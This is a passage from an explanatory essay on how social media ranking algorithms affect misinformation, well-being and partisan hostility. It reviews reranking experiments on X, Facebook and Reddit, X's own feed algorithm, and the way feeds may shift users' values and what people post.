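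Facebook did correct parts of the formula in 2020. It reduced the weight of predicted reshares for posts about politics and health, and in September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. *The Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and violent material, and were as active as before. So the company had kept a harmful weight for years with little benefit. It might have found the problem sooner if it had regularly checked the proxy against the value, for example by asking people which of their recent conversations on Facebook had meant something to them.

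### Comparing well-being between countries

A global platform could try to avoid such proxies by asking people directly about their well-being, but it would have to ask in dozens of languages. One of the most common questionnaires, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, has five statements, including "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." Shigehiro Oishi (2006) found that Chinese participants who were quite satisfied with their lives were more reluctant to agree with that statement than equally satisfied Americans. Perhaps agreeing sounds smug to them. The scale has the same problem as the values questionnaires that fail tests of measurement invariance, so a platform shouldn't conclude from a lower average in Chengdu than in Chicago that its feed serves people in Chengdu worse.

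Experiments within each country avoid part of the problem. In the model used earlier for values surveys, an answer is t + k × v, a baseline readiness to agree plus well-being (v) multiplied by how strongly it affects the answer. If a platform randomly gives some people in one country a new feed, t is the same for both groups, so the difference in their answers is

k × (change in v)

The platform can then tell whether the feed helped or hurt in each country. To compare the sizes of the effects, it also needs k to be the same in both countries, which is a weaker requirement than the one for comparing averages. But the platform still has to decide what counts as well-being.

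### Experiments on hostility between parties

Researchers have tested value-based ranking most thoroughly on affective polarisation, or hostility towards supporters of the other party. They usually measure this hostility with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. As the page loaded, a browser extension sent the posts in each person's feed to a language model, which was used to detect the same eight anti-democratic and hostile attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used in their mock feed. The extension moved posts expressing these attitudes down for some people and up for others, while control groups kept X's order. In the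 ten-day study, people who saw fewer of these posts ended up about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than controls, and people who saw more ended up about 2.5 degrees colder.

The study by Piccardi and colleagues is strong evidence that ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents, partly because the effect ran in both directions. According to the journal's summary, the researchers didn't need X's permission, so the company had no say in what they tested. But the ten-day study was too short to show whether the change would last.

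In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a longer trial. They invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, had experts judge the entries, and tested three winners and two algorithms of their own. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 Americans. A browser extension altered what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, except for a control group of about 2,700 who kept the platforms' usual ranking.

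| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Add news | Inserted stories from 95 credible and politically varied sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| Promote bridging, demote toxic | Moved compassionate or reasoned posts up, and insults and outrage down | −0.042 |
| Promote bridging | Only moved compassionate or reasoned posts up | Not significant |
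| Challenge stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for instance, liberals took conservative positions | Not significant |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray, Baker and colleagues compare this with the average rise in the United States over recent decades, about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of that rise.

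The effect is small and the evidence for it is not overwhelming. The researchers had ten main outcomes. If no algorithm had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. But the effect is probably real, because all five estimates for polarisation were in the same direction and the size is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The data don't show which algorithm works best, because the differences between them were well within what chance could produce. The result for diverse approval therefore isn't good evidence against bridging, especially since a language model guessed what each side would approve of and nobody on either side voted.

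The trial illustrates that whether an algorithm succeeds depends on the level at which one measures success. Stray, Baker and colleagues chose the news algorithm to teach people more about current events. It failed by that measure, with no significant effect on what people knew, but it was one of the two algorithms that clearly reduced polarisation.

Users judged the new feeds slightly worse. Scores on four questions from the Neely index fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, and by more for the algorithms that added news (0.068) or challenged stereotypes (0.064). *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's summary of the results, suggests this may be because nobody had tested the algorithms on users first, or because news about the other side is a bit depressing. The trial found no effect on well-being and a small rise in trust in other people (1.7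 points out of 100).

Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Nobody knows why X was different. If the result holds, X could have reduced hostility and increased the time users spent there, so platforms can't assume that every improvement will cost them money.

Someone also has to decide whether the change in feeling was an improvement. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, and the index counts both as success. A person who ranks group loyalty among her highest values might see the second change as a loss. The researchers say they want to make conflict constructive, not get rid of it, but a feeling thermometer can't distinguish people who have learned to disagree politely from people who have stopped caring about politics.

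### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Those experiments tested rankings that researchers had designed, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the users had been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching it off as well as on.

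| Effect on | Switching on (about 1,200 people) | Switching off (about 3,760 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative opinions on policy and current events | +0.12 | None detected |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | None detected | None detected |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | None detected |

The effects are in standard deviations. In percentages, 25.2% of people who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The change seems to have happened mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

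Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to. X's algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations, and those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The algorithm therefore also changed the chronological feed they would see after turning it off. At the end of the study, that feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

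This may help explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effects when they put Facebook and Instagram users on a chronological feed. If the algorithm had already influenced users' politics before the experiment, switching it off would not reveal that influence.

Another possible explanation is that people on the chronological feed had chosen it, since the algorithm was the default. They were older, better educated and more interested in news, and they may have reacted differently for reasons that nobody measured. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could observe, but they accept that something like a stronger desire for control could contribute. The experiment also covers only one platform in one summer, and X has changed its ranking a good deal since.

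The chronological-feed experiment found no change in polarisation, while the other two experiments found one. These results are compatible because returning to a chronological feed is very different from demoting hostile posts. A chronological feed is full of posts about whatever the user's friends are angry about.

### Feeds that change their users' values

Researchers usually treat people's values as a fixed standard and ask how well a feed matches them. If feeds can change what people think is important, that standard may move too. Take the woman from the earlier example, who ranked caring first while her feed promoted tradition, then independent thought, wealth and caring, which gave a rank correlation of −0.4. Suppose that after a year of reading the feed she puts tradition first, followed by caring, independent thought and wealth. The correlation is now

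ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / 60 = 0.4

An auditor who checked only the two correlations would conclude that the feed had become much better aligned with her values, even though it hadn't changed.

Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions and policy priorities, which are less stable than basic values, so their study doesn't show that X changes how people rank tradition against caring. Seven weeks may be too short to change that ranking. But the priorities people give a platform through sliders and surveys probably reflect their current concerns as well as their deep values. A man who has read about crime every day for two months may well turn up the slider for the security of society, and a feed that followed his instructions exactly would then show him more crime.

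The same problem affects Epstein and colleagues' audit of X, which used posts from followed accounts as its baseline. If the algorithm influences whom people follow, it also affects the baseline, and the amplification measure may underestimate the algorithm's total influence. Those posts could also match people's values partly because people adopt the values of the accounts they read.

A platform could reduce the problem by recording people's values when they join and judging the feed by those, but this would hold a thirty-year-old to what she thought at nineteen. Values also change for good reasons, as when someone comes to care about rivers because a neighbour posts about one. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) suggest comparing how people's preferences shift under a recommender with how they would have shifted under one that designers consider safe, and penalising the difference. The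 safe recommender is hard to choose. Even a chronological feed, the obvious candidate, may on X already contain accounts that the algorithm recommended.

A platform could also keep a random group of new users on a simpler feed and compare how the two groups' values develop. If the values diverge, the platform could show people how their priorities had changed and ask whether they were glad of it. The feed would already have influenced the people answering, so their answers couldn't prove whether the change was good. But someone dismayed to learn how much more she now cared about other people's wealth would have a good reason to change her settings.

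### Effects on what people post

All three experiments changed what some people read while everyone else went on posting as usual. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such experiments miss how ranking changes what people post. People learn which messages the ranking spreads and adjust their posts, which over time changes the supply for everybody, including people who use a chronological feed. A platform could therefore do serious damage even if experiments on individual readers found no effect. The Polish party that turned to attacks is an example, if its account is accurate.

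Stray, Baker and colleagues expect the same mechanism to work in favour of better rankings. If constructive posts did well on a whole platform, journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more of them. Less hostile users might also share less hostile posts. The experiment also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their reading. For these reasons, they think polarisation would fall more on a platform that adopted such a ranking than it did in their experiment.

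That is plausible but untested, and an experiment that randomises individual readers can't test it. A platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities or countries and compare them with others, which requires a company's cooperation or a network that outsiders can build on. Some members of the team are developing open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes MySky, a Bluesky feed that combines signs of a user's interests with a measure of whether a post is constructive, which an angry post can be. More than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. Because they chose the feed, comparing them with other users wouldn't show its effects, and they are too small a share of Bluesky's users to give most people who post there a reason to write for them.

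If such a feed became popular, authors would learn to write posts that score well on its classifier, as they learned to write posts that draw replies on X. A politician might discover that an attack ranks well as long as it opens with a kind word about the other side. Measured constructiveness would then rise, even though the rest of the attack hadn't changed.
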